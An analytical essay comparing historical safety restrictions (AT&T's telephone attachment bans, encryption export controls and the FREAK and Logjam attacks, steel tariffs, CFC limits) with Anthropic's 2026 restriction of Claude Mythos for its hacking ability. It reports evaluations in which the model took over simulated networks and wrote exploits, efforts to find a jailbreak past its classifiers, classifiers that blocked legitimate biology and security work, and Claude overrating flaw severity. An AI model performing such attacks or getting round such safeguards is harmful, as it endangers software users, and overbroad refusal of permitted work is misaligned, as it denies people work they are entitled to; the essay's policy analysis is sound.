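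## What happened when earlier technologies were restricted in the name of safety?

Some older disputes over technology and safety have had years or decades to develop, while the outcome of the current disputes over AI is still unknown. Americans have argued about whether telephones not supplied by the phone company would damage the network, whether foreigners should have strong encryption, whether imported steel endangers national security, and whether common refrigerants destroy the ozone layer. In each case somebody stood to gain from the restriction, but the dangers ranged from slight to severe.

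### AT&T and other people's telephones

For much of the twentieth century, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) ran long-distance service in the United States and local service for more than 80 per cent of the country's telephones. Its subsidiary Western Electric made the equipment. AT&T argued that devices of unknown quality could damage the network that all its customers shared, which was plausible because a telephone sends electrical signals into the network. The regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), eventually wrote its rules to prevent four harms, which its *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68* (2000) lists as electrical hazards to telephone workers, damage to equipment, faults in billing machinery, and worse service for people who were not on the call.

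AT&T's terms of service forbade customers to attach anything the telephone company had not supplied, and AT&T could cut off anyone who disobeyed. As Judge Oakes explained in *Litton Systems Inc v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1983), this ban preserved AT&T's monopoly over telephones after Alexander Graham Bell's patents expired. State regulators, and later the FCC, approved the ban.

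The ban covered even the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto a telephone so that people nearby could not overhear the conversation. Customers had used more than 125,000 of them since 1921. The manufacturer complained to the FCC in 1948 and waited seven years for a decision. The FCC found that the cup did no physical harm to the network. AT&T's only claim of a physical effect was that such a clumsy attachment would cause people to leave the phone off the hook, which the FCC dismissed as "largely conjectural." But the FCC upheld the ban because a user who pressed the cup to their face sounded quieter and less clear to the person at the other end.

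A federal appeals court overturned that decision in *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956). AT&T had conceded that customers could get the same privacy by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which muffled the voice about as much. Judge Bazelon pointed out that whether customers used the device or a hand, it affected only the two people on the call. He held that customers may use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

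AT&T revised its terms but continued to ban most outside equipment, including the Carterfone, which a Texan named Thomas Carter began selling in 1959. The device connected telephone calls to two-way radios. An operator placed the handset in a cradle, and the Carterfone switched on the radio transmitter whenever the caller spoke. AT&T argued that it needed complete control of the system because otherwise nobody would be responsible for making the parts work together. It also expected outside manufacturers to resist any improvement that made their products obsolete.

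The FCC rejected both arguments in 1968. Writing for the commission, Johnson (1968) objected in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* that AT&T's terms prohibited "harmless as well as harmful devices". AT&T could still set reasonable standards for devices or block those that caused harm. The telephone companies said they had not known that the Carterfone was harmless, but Johnson considered this irrelevant because they would have banned it anyway. A ban that ignores whether a device is dangerous looks like pretext, although a cautious engineer might also ban all devices to avoid having to test them.

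### The protective box

AT&T responded to the Carterfone ruling by allowing outside equipment only if customers connected it through a protective device, which they paid AT&T to supply, install and maintain. The main alternative was certification, which would let equipment that met technical standards connect directly. Objectors told the FCC that the new terms still assumed in advance that outside equipment would cause harm. The FCC let the terms take effect in early 1969 without approving them.

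The National Academy of Sciences' *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970) concluded that uncontrolled connection would harm the telephone network. Its panel included executives from AT&T and Bell Laboratories as well as engineers from Xerox and Univac. The panel found that either the protective devices or a properly enforced certification programme would protect the network adequately. The choice between the two therefore depended on cost and competition, which the panel had not been asked to judge.

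Evidence of actual harm was harder to find. An association of state regulators and 17 state commissions studied 1,523 cases of trouble with customers' own equipment, and announced in April 1973 that such equipment had made telephone service worse. According to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*, the FCC replied five weeks later that the data showed no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and telephone companies' equipment. The states had counted faults without a baseline, the mistake that estimating marginal risk is meant to prevent.

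At least one product did have a dangerous flaw. PhoneMate wanted to sell an answering machine that was badly designed and could harm the network in some circumstances, although the FCC had assumed that a machine running on four batteries could not. AT&T and PhoneMate settled the matter by putting a protective circuit inside every machine, so customers no longer needed a separate box.

The boxes gave AT&T considerable control over its competitors. In *United States v. American Tel. & Tel. Co*, Greene (1981) reviewed the government's evidence that the boxes were overengineered, often late and sometimes incompatible with competitors' products. Customers also took the requirement as a sign that other companies' equipment was unsafe. Internally, AT&T had concluded that some form of certification was feasible, but opposed it to protect its revenue and market position. It later withheld support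 for certification to "buy time" while it reorganised to face competition.

Greene was only deciding whether the case should continue, and AT&T had not yet presented its defence. The parties settled in 1982, before a final verdict, and AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies. In a separate case brought by Litton, a competing equipment maker, a jury found that AT&T had known the boxes were unnecessary and had defended them in bad faith. Judge Conner entered a judgment of about $277 million, and the appeals court upheld the verdict in 1983. When General Dynamics sued AT&T over the same period, Judge Nordberg refused to treat the Litton findings as binding.

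AT&T gave the court in Litton's case a more respectable explanation. It said that setting standards for its own competitors might have violated antitrust law, and that good equipment could be dangerous if badly installed. Both concerns were reasonable, but a regulator could have dealt with them by running the certification programme itself. AT&T also conceded that it never had statistically meaningful data on harm.

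Some of the monopoly's profits may have benefited the public. Telephone companies said they overcharged for sophisticated equipment to keep home telephone service cheap. When the Fourth Circuit upheld the FCC's replacement for the boxes in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), one judge dissented, partly because he expected households to pay higher rates. The majority noted that the companies claimed to sell the boxes at cost. If that was true, losing them would not reduce revenue. Subsidising home service was a legitimate aim, but it was unrelated to protecting the network.

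In October 1975 the FCC announced a replacement, a registration programme with 112 pages of procedures and technical specifications. Manufacturers could register any model that met them, and customers could then plug it in without a box. The telephone companies' own equipment had to meet the same standards, although the FCC exempted most of what they already had in use. By 2000, when the FCC proposed handing most of the standard-setting to industry, customers could buy cheap telephones, modems and other equipment from many suppliers. Carriers still wanted rules to protect their networks, and the FCC intended to keep the prohibition on the four harms. A much narrower restriction had been enough to control a real danger.

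### Weak encryption for foreigners

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American intelligence agencies feared that foreign governments and terrorists would use it to hide their communications, and the police feared that criminals would do the same. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) found that export controls had two main purposes. The first was to delay the spread of strong encryption. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually be able to read less of the world's traffic, but delay let them keep reading messages in the meantime. The second purpose was to let the government monitor and influence commercial encryption, since companies had to explain their products to officials before exporting them.

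The United States classed encryption as a munition, so until 1983 every export required an individual licence from the State Department. The government then relaxed the rules in stages. By 1992, companies could export ordinary software fairly easily if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key of *n* bits has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible values, and an attacker can try them all. At a billion guesses per second, the search would take at most:

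| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | about 72,000 trillion | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | about 10<sup>22</sup> years |

Computers were slower in the early 1990s, but 40-bit keys did not stay even modestly secure for long. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations and some larger computers to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key by the export version of Netscape's web browser. It took eight days. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

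The rules made exceptions for some trusted customers, such as banks and American-controlled companies abroad, which could generally get licences for stronger encryption. Other distinctions made less sense. In 1994 officials ruled that anyone could export a textbook containing complete encryption programs, but that a diskette with the same programs required a licence. A foreign intelligence service could easily have retyped the programs from the book, so the restriction on the diskette would mainly have inconvenienced people who needed them quickly.

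The procedures also fell short of the standards that courts apply to other restrictions. According to the National Research Council, the State Department could take as long as it liked to decide on an export licence for a munition and could refuse it on very general grounds. The applicant could not ask a court to review the decision. Officials did not have to consider whether foreigners could already buy an equivalent product elsewhere, nor did they have to review the munitions list periodically.

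The intelligence agencies nevertheless had a serious case. The National Research Council accepted that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" on the worldwide spread of encryption, and that reading hostile governments' messages was a legitimate aim. It expected the controls to work less well over time because they could slow the sale of products but not the spread of knowledge. The controls also made Americans less secure, because many companies did not want to maintain two versions of a product and so often sold Americans the same weak encryption they exported.

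Thirteen of the committee's 16 members had security clearances and saw classified material. They concluded that the secret details mattered in particular operations but were not essential to the policy debate. Their conclusion is more informative than a government's assurance that the public would agree if it knew the secrets, because the committee did not run the programme it was judging. The committee's recommendations, which the programmer Gilmore (1996) posted online in *NRC Cryptography Report*, included keeping encryption legal within the United States and gradually relaxing the export controls without eliminating them.

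It is hard to find a company that gained from these controls the way AT&T gained from its boxes. American software companies opposed them because they lost sales, and foreign competitors gained an opportunity. The intelligence agencies gained power, but their wish to read foreign messages was the official reason for the policy, so there was little to hide. The controls are better described as a sincere restriction that was becoming too broad. Using them to influence commercial products is more suspect, because that influence would have appealed to the agencies even if the controls delayed nobody.

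### Bernstein, and the weaknesses of 2015

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he would need a licence, and in 1995 he sued. A federal judge ruled the following year that computer source code is a form of speech. In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed, by two votes to one, that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. It objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and provided too little supervision by judges.

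Bernstein's victory did not become a lasting precedent, because the appeals court withdrew its opinion in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed the controls. Companies could now export encryption of any strength to most private customers after a single technical review, and people who published source code online usually only had to notify the government. The lawsuit was not the only reason for the change, since lobbying by the software industry and the spread of foreign products also contributed.

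The old rules continued to cause harm after the government relaxed them. To qualify for easy export in the 1990s, software using 40-bit encryption also had to set up connections with a public key of no more than 512 bits. Web servers supported these weak "export-grade" settings so that foreign browsers could connect. Many servers still supported them in 2015, when researchers discovered two ways to exploit them.

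In the FREAK attack, someone who controls part of the network between a browser and a website alters the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server replies with a 512-bit key, and a flaw in the browser makes it accept this key, which it never asked for. The attacker then breaks the key and can read or change the traffic between the browser and the website. Researchers broke such a key with about $100 of rented computing time. Their scans found that more than a third of websites with trusted certificates still accepted export-grade keys.

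Logjam exploited Diffie–Hellman, a different method of agreeing on keys. Many servers used the same 512-bit prime number, so an attacker could spend about a week on calculations for that number and then break individual connections in a minute or two. About 8 per cent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

Careless programming was partly to blame for FREAK and Logjam, since engineers could have removed the weak settings years earlier. But the settings existed only because of a policy intended to protect Americans, and the vulnerable websites included some belonging to the US government. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how much useful information the delay produced, so outsiders can't tell whether the policy did more good than harm. Any estimate made in 2000 would have left out these two flaws because they hadn't been discovered yet.

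### Steel, aluminium and national security

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The oil quotas that Stigler studied relied on an earlier version of this law. In early 2018 the Commerce Department found that steel and aluminium imports were such a threat. It argued that the armed forces needed healthy commercial producers, because military orders alone would not keep a mill open and the country could not quickly rebuild the industry in a war. China's huge excess capacity was also pushing down world prices. In March, President Trump imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium.

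The Defense Department was less alarmed. Defense Secretary James Mattis wrote that the military needed about 3 per cent of American production of each metal, and that imports did not stop the department from getting what it needed. He agreed that unfairly traded imports could harm national security, but he preferred targeted tariffs and worried about the effect on allies. Canada, one of the closest allies, was the largest foreign supplier of both metals.

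If the military needs 3 per cent of current production, total output could fall by 90 per cent and still be more than three times what the military needs. Even then, a particular grade could run short. The Commerce Department's strongest example was high-purity aluminium for military aircraft, which only one American smelter could still produce. But a subsidy or a long-term purchase contract would have protected that smelter more directly than a tariff on nearly all imported aluminium. Its owner shut it down in 2022 because of energy prices, even though the tariff was still in force.

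Several of Trump's decisions suggested other motives. In March 2018 he temporarily exempted Canada and Mexico, but wrote on Twitter that the tariffs would come off only if they signed a new trade agreement. In August he doubled the steel tariff on Turkey during a dispute over an imprisoned American pastor, saying that relations with Turkey were "not good at this time". An appeals court later upheld the increase. A president can sincerely want a strong steel industry and also use tariffs as a bargaining tool, so these decisions suggest mixed motives but do not show that the Commerce Department invented its concerns.

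American metal producers gained from higher prices at the expense of companies that buy metal. The US International Trade Commission estimated in 2023 that the tariffs had reduced production in industries that use steel and aluminium by about $3.4 billion a year, which was more than the producers had gained. Buyers could ask the government to exempt a product they could not get in the US, but American steelmakers could object, which gave the protected companies a say over their customers' supplies.

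China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey challenged the tariffs at the WTO. The United States relied on GATT's security exception, Article XXI, which lets a country take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including "war or other emergency in international relations". The United States argued that these words left the decision entirely to the country concerned.

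In December 2022 the WTO panels ruled against the United States. They held that a country may have wide discretion over what is necessary, but that a panel can decide whether an emergency exists. Global overcapacity in steel was a serious economic problem, but the panels did not think it was comparable to a war or a severe international crisis, so they did not have to decide whether the American government was sincere.

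The Biden administration, which had kept most of the tariffs and replaced some with quotas for allies, rejected the rulings. It said the WTO had no authority to second-guess a member's security decisions and that it would not remove the tariffs. In January 2023 it appealed to the Appellate Body, which still had no members. The American position is reasonable in that few governments would let a trade panel decide whether they face a threat. But if nobody else may examine a government's security claims, that government can apply the security exception to almost anything.

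In 2020 Trump extended the tariffs to products such as nails, wire and car bumpers, because higher steel prices had made it harder for American companies that made such goods to compete. After returning to office, he ended the exemptions for allies in March 2025 and raised most of the tariffs to 50 per cent in June. That month the government also began taxing the steel in washing machines, refrigerators and dishwashers. In August it added another 407 product categories, after creating a process for American manufacturers to propose additions.

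The argument for a tariff on cheap foreign dishwashers is that they reduce demand for American steel, which weakens the mills the armed forces may depend on in a war. Each step is plausible, but the same reasoning could justify a tariff on anything made of metal. The law also sets no date by which the president must end a tariff.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. They do not burn and are not very poisonous, which made them seem unusually safe. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy ozone, which shields people, animals and crops from ultraviolet radiation:

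Cl + O<sub>3</sub> → ClO + O<sub>2</sub>

ClO + O → Cl + O<sub>2</sub>

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join. Later amendments required a complete phase-out, which rich countries had to finish by 1996.

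The evidence grew stronger as the rules became stricter. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone above their Antarctic station was thinning sharply each spring. Aircraft measurements in 1987 linked the loss to chlorine, and in March 1988 an international panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had also declined over the populated northern hemisphere.

DuPont, the American chemical company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, resisted regulation for more than a decade. In 1975 it promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone. It cut back its research into substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed less likely, then announced in 1986 that it would support international limits. In early 1988, three senators reminded DuPont of its promise. On 4 March it refused to stop production, but it changed its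 mind on 24 March, nine days after the NASA panel published its findings.

DuPont could profit from a ban, which made it a potential bootlegger in Yandle's sense. CFCs were cheap, and many companies could make them. The substitutes cost several times as much, so few customers would have bought them while CFCs remained legal. They also required research that DuPont could afford more easily than its smaller competitors. An international limit suited DuPont better than an American one because its foreign competitors had to obey it too.

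This commercial interest helps to explain why DuPont supported a treaty in 1986. It does not explain the reversal of March 1988 very well, because the evidence had changed in three weeks and the profits available from substitutes hardly had. Whatever DuPont's motives, the evidence of damage came from scientists at universities and government agencies, and DuPont had spent years arguing that the danger was uncertain.

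The treaty also avoided some of the faults of a restriction designed to benefit one company. It applied to DuPont's own CFCs, gave poorer countries an extra ten years and created a fund to help them switch. Governments could make exceptions for essential uses, such as asthma inhalers. The parties had to review the controls regularly against new scientific evidence, and tightened them several times.

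The restrictions on CFCs also had failures. Smugglers brought large quantities into the United States in the 1990s. Monitoring stations detected that emissions of one banned CFC had risen again after 2012, and researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the increase became public. Many of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too, which gave the chemical companies another market for new products.

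The treaty still worked. According to a United Nations assessment published in January 2023, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. NASA scientists estimated in 2009 that without limits on CFCs, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065.

### How far the comparisons with AI go

We cannot infer from these cases how often safety restrictions are justified. People remember the AT&T boxes because AT&T lost and the Montreal Protocol because it succeeded, while many restrictions that worked reasonably well have been forgotten. Critics of AI companies can cite AT&T and their defenders can cite the Montreal Protocol, but neither example is evidence of whether a particular AI model is dangerous.

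The telephone case is encouraging about less restrictive alternatives, but they may work less well for AI. An engineer can measure the voltage that a telephone puts on the line, and whether that voltage is safe doesn't depend on who is calling. The risk of answering a request to an AI model often depends on who is asking. An explanation of a software flaw, for example, may help a defender fix it or an attacker exploit it, so a technical standard cannot always separate harmless uses from harmful ones. The FCC's method is easier to copy, which was to write down the specific harms and let anyone who met the standards connect. AT&T's competitors then no longer had to buy protective equipment from AT&T.

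Encryption is a closer comparison because encryption programs and model weights are both very easy to copy, so restrictions mainly delay their spread. Encryption controls may have delayed it by years, whereas open-weight models have recently caught up with closed ones in cybersecurity within months. But a student could write an encryption program alone, while developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train a leading model. Encryption also only hides a crime or a military plan, whereas an AI system might help carry it out, so a short delay could matter more for AI.

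FREAK and Logjam show the risk of restrictions that deliberately leave a product weaker for some users. Someone has to maintain the weak version, and other people's software may come to depend on it. The risk is greater for a limitation built into software that others install than for a classifier that a company can switch off on its own servers.

The metal tariffs show how a broad definition of national security can allow a restriction to expand, though they offer little evidence about technical hazards. The Commerce Department treated the health of an industry as part of national security, and the government later extended the tariffs from steel to appliances without having to show that appliances were dangerous. A government that defines AI security to include its own companies' lead over foreign competitors could justify a similar expansion.

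The main difference between AI and the ozone case is the quality of the evidence. A CFC molecule does the same damage whichever company made it, and scientists in many countries could measure both the chemical and the ozone. So DuPont could not hide or exaggerate the problem for long. But most of the evidence about AI misuse is in the developers' records.

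## Why was Claude Mythos kept from most users?

Outsiders could check some of the developer's evidence about Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan a general release, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Only members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, could use it.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the 11 launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google and Apple, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of text, each roughly a word) fed into the model and $125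 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source organisations.

Anthropic claimed that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

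In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) traced the OpenBSD fix through public records and found that the surrounding code was indeed 27 years old. He also cited an experiment in which Anthropic asked its models to turn known Firefox flaws into working exploits. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

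Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network, which took 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a newer version took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to complete AISI's second simulation.

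The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would defeat a well-defended system. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* points out that the model was roughly level with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on isolated tasks. Its added risk therefore came mostly from long, multi-step attacks. Anthropic's lead was also short, as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored almost as high on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

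### From 50 organisations to the public

On 2 June, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Techzine, citing the Financial Times, reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also gained access.

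A week later, nine weeks after the original announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone. It also gave Glasswing members Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview that was the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed. Both models cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60 per cent less than Mythos Preview. Anthropic soon had to suspend both models because of the Commerce Department's directive, but later restored them.

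Fable 5 had classifiers that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks in Anthropic's tests, which did not include attempts to evade them. Outsiders competing for a reward spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats the safeguards, and found none. AISI made some progress towards one in a brief test.

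### Danger, computing power, publicity or sales?

Anthropic widened access to Mythos as its safeguards improved, and kept the hacking abilities restricted even after releasing the rest. This is what one would expect if it restricted the model because of the danger. In April it had also announced that it would try new safeguards on a less capable Opus model before releasing anything like Mythos to the public.

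In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had strong enough safeguards for a general release. Seven days later, though, it described its safeguards as robust enough, and it can hardly have built and tested them in a week. The 2 June post called for safeguards that were both strong and precise, and Anthropic may then have decided to do without the precision. When it launched Fable 5, it said it had put a fast, safe release first, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

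Anthropic may also have lacked the computers to serve everyone. Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much as Fable 5, which suggests that it was expensive to run, although a price can include a large profit. The $100 million of free use does not rule out a shortage, because at list price it would have bought at most 4 trillion input tokens. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* cites a report that Meta's employees had recently used more than 60 trillion tokens in a month. Anthropic could therefore have supplied 50 organisations without being able to supply the public.

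By June, Anthropic was evidently short of computing power. It planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge extra for it until it had enough capacity to stop. But the shortage doesn't explain why Anthropic kept restricting Mythos 5, which was the same model at the same price and so presumably took about as much computing power to serve.

Critics had said that OpenAI restricted GPT-2 for publicity. Willison remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, though he thought Anthropic's caution was justified. Casey Newton of Platformer, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, asked outside experts about the hype. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told him that Glasswing was "a big deal, and really necessary".

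A publicity campaign would probably exaggerate, and Anthropic did overstate how serious many of the flaws were. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. But outside security firms checked 1,752 flaws that Claude had rated high or critical and confirmed that 90.6 per cent were real, according to a news report reposted on longform.social. Claude may be bad at judging severity, in which case the exaggeration was an honest error that also helped Anthropic's publicity. Publicity also doesn't explain why Anthropic kept blocking security work for months after the headlines, when the blocks mostly annoyed customers.

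The fourth explanation is that Anthropic wanted to win over large firms. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners and also resell Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Anthropic is unlikely to have wanted to charge big companies extra for an exclusive product, because nine weeks later it released nearly the same abilities to everyone at less than half the price. It may still have wanted to win their business first and sell to everyone else later. In August it added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a code-scanning product that SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* describes as a test version for Enterprise customers. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* notes that these customers received the model's findings but could not use the model directly. This gave Anthropic something to sell to large customers,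 but it was also a sensible way to share a dangerous tool.

### Who went without

Small developers waited nine weeks for a model that was also much better at ordinary programming. Mythos Preview scored 93.9 per cent on a standard coding test, compared with 80.8 per cent for Opus 4.6. Willison, who was not a partner, wrote that he could accept the delay.

All 11 launch partners were based in the United States. A foreign company that used Windows or Linux would benefit from the partners' fixes but could not scan its own software with the model. The June expansion helped some foreign organisations. However, Anthropic limited the later Mythos 5.1 to certain vetted American organisations until October, according to the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026).

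Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, could apply for access, but for many the main effect was more work. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a program that transfers data for an enormous number of devices. In May he spent hours checking five flaws that Anthropic had called confirmed, and only one was a real vulnerability, of low severity. Anthropic later sent him 45 more reports. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) tracked 34 of them. As of November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity, and nine were awaiting assessment. Stenberg has also credited Anthropic with finding a significant flaw, which curl fixed in October.

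Once Fable 5 was out, the classifiers became the main obstacle. On launch day, Anthropic said they were triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average and acknowledged that some of the requests they caught were harmless. Even with a low average, a few people can be heavily affected. Suppose 4 per cent of sessions concern security or biology, and the classifiers reroute all of those and 0.5 per cent of the rest. The average is then about 4.5 per cent, but biologists and security workers can't use Fable 5 for their work at all.

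Anthropic at first rerouted most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, then narrowed the block in August. The difficulty was real, because Mythos 5 had outperformed specialised models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Biologists whose questions were blocked still got an answer from Opus 4.8, which is much better than a refusal, and Anthropic planned to give a small number of researchers a version without the biology classifiers.

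### Proving that you are a defender

Security workers can avoid some of the blocking by joining Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. It began as a free scheme for the Opus and Sonnet models, for people whose legitimate work had triggered the classifiers. On 6 October, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into it and divided it into three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Monitoring networks, responding to attacks, analysing malware |
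| Red Team Access | Organisations | Testing systems by attacking them with permission |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, including former Glasswing members | The most sensitive work |

Higher tiers have fewer blocks but require stricter identity checks and security controls. Everyone must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. PyTorchKR reports that Defense Access users must also adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys, the passwords that let their own software call the model, by 15 December. In *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use*, the blogger claudenews (2026) approved of the tiers but objected that users had to accept surveillance to get access, and that Anthropic had a lot of discretion over what counts as responsible research.

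As of early December, anyone can use the Fable, Opus and Sonnet models, whose safeguards "block most cyber work", according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Verified users can also use Mythos models up to 5.2, with safeguards that depend on the user's tier.

OpenAI's trusted access scheme for GPT-5.5 is similar. It also has three levels, and OpenAI also decides for itself who counts as a defender. The main difference was that in April OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public and restricted certain uses, whereas Anthropic kept a model of similar ability from the public altogether. With Fable 5, Anthropic adopted much the same approach as OpenAI.

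### Did defenders use the head start?

In April, Stamos estimated that defenders had about six months before open-weight models caught up at finding bugs. He was roughly right, since Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 when its weights came out in November.

Large companies used the time well, by their own and Anthropic's accounts. A Palo Alto Networks release in May contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* reports that Mozilla's April release of Firefox fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, more than 20 times its monthly average. Outsiders cannot count the flaws that companies fix in their own products without disclosing them.

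They can count some of the open-source fixes, because Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws it finds. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, analysed the version dated 2 November. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives his breakdown:

| Status | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
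| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| **Total in the ledger** | **7,349** |

Anthropic had found another 30,617 possible flaws that were not in the ledger. Since early September its total had grown by nearly 12,000, but the number marked fixed had risen by only 15.

Anthropic's dashboard gives a higher figure of 629 fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the figure includes every flaw for which the maintainers have published a fix, even if they never replied to Anthropic's report. He also notes that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, which may account for the company's harsh tone. But 629 is only about an eighth of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported.

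Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment when his article appeared, but it had given its explanation a month earlier in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Its models had found more than 29,000 possible flaws, and its staff had reviewed only about 6,000. It therefore offered maintainers a free scanner that sends them findings directly. This is faster, but it shifts the checking from Anthropic's staff to the maintainers. In August, Anthropic had also announced a $35 million fund for open-source security.

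On 16 November, a week after VulnCheck published its analysis, Anthropic announced that from January it will normally make serious flaws public 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, and other flaws after 45 days. Its reason, given in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), is that when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months, which is consistent with this. Anthropic also admitted that some serious flaws had passed the old 90-day deadline without being published.

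Shorter deadlines pressure maintainers to act, but if they can't keep up, attackers will learn about unfixed flaws. Anthropic says it will include a patch with its reports where possible and allow more time for software that is hard to update. Keeping the flaws secret is also dangerous, because anyone who broke into Anthropic could steal a list of thousands of them.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and suggested that the danger had been overstated. But the figure would be about as low if the flaws had been dangerous and defenders had fixed them in time. The lack of visible misuse of GPT-2 is ambiguous in the same way. The figure also leaves out the thousands of flaws not yet public.

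The restriction gave open-source volunteers a head start but no additional staff, and most of that head start has so far gone unused. Open-source projects had made only 75 fixes by June, when the software vendor SecurityPal (2026) blamed the gap between them and large companies on differences in staff and budgets.

### Was the restriction justified?

The evidence for restricting Mythos Preview in April was good by the standards of AI disputes. Anthropic identified a specific harm, and AISI confirmed that the model could carry out long attacks that earlier models could not. The main gap was that nobody had published tests against well-defended networks.

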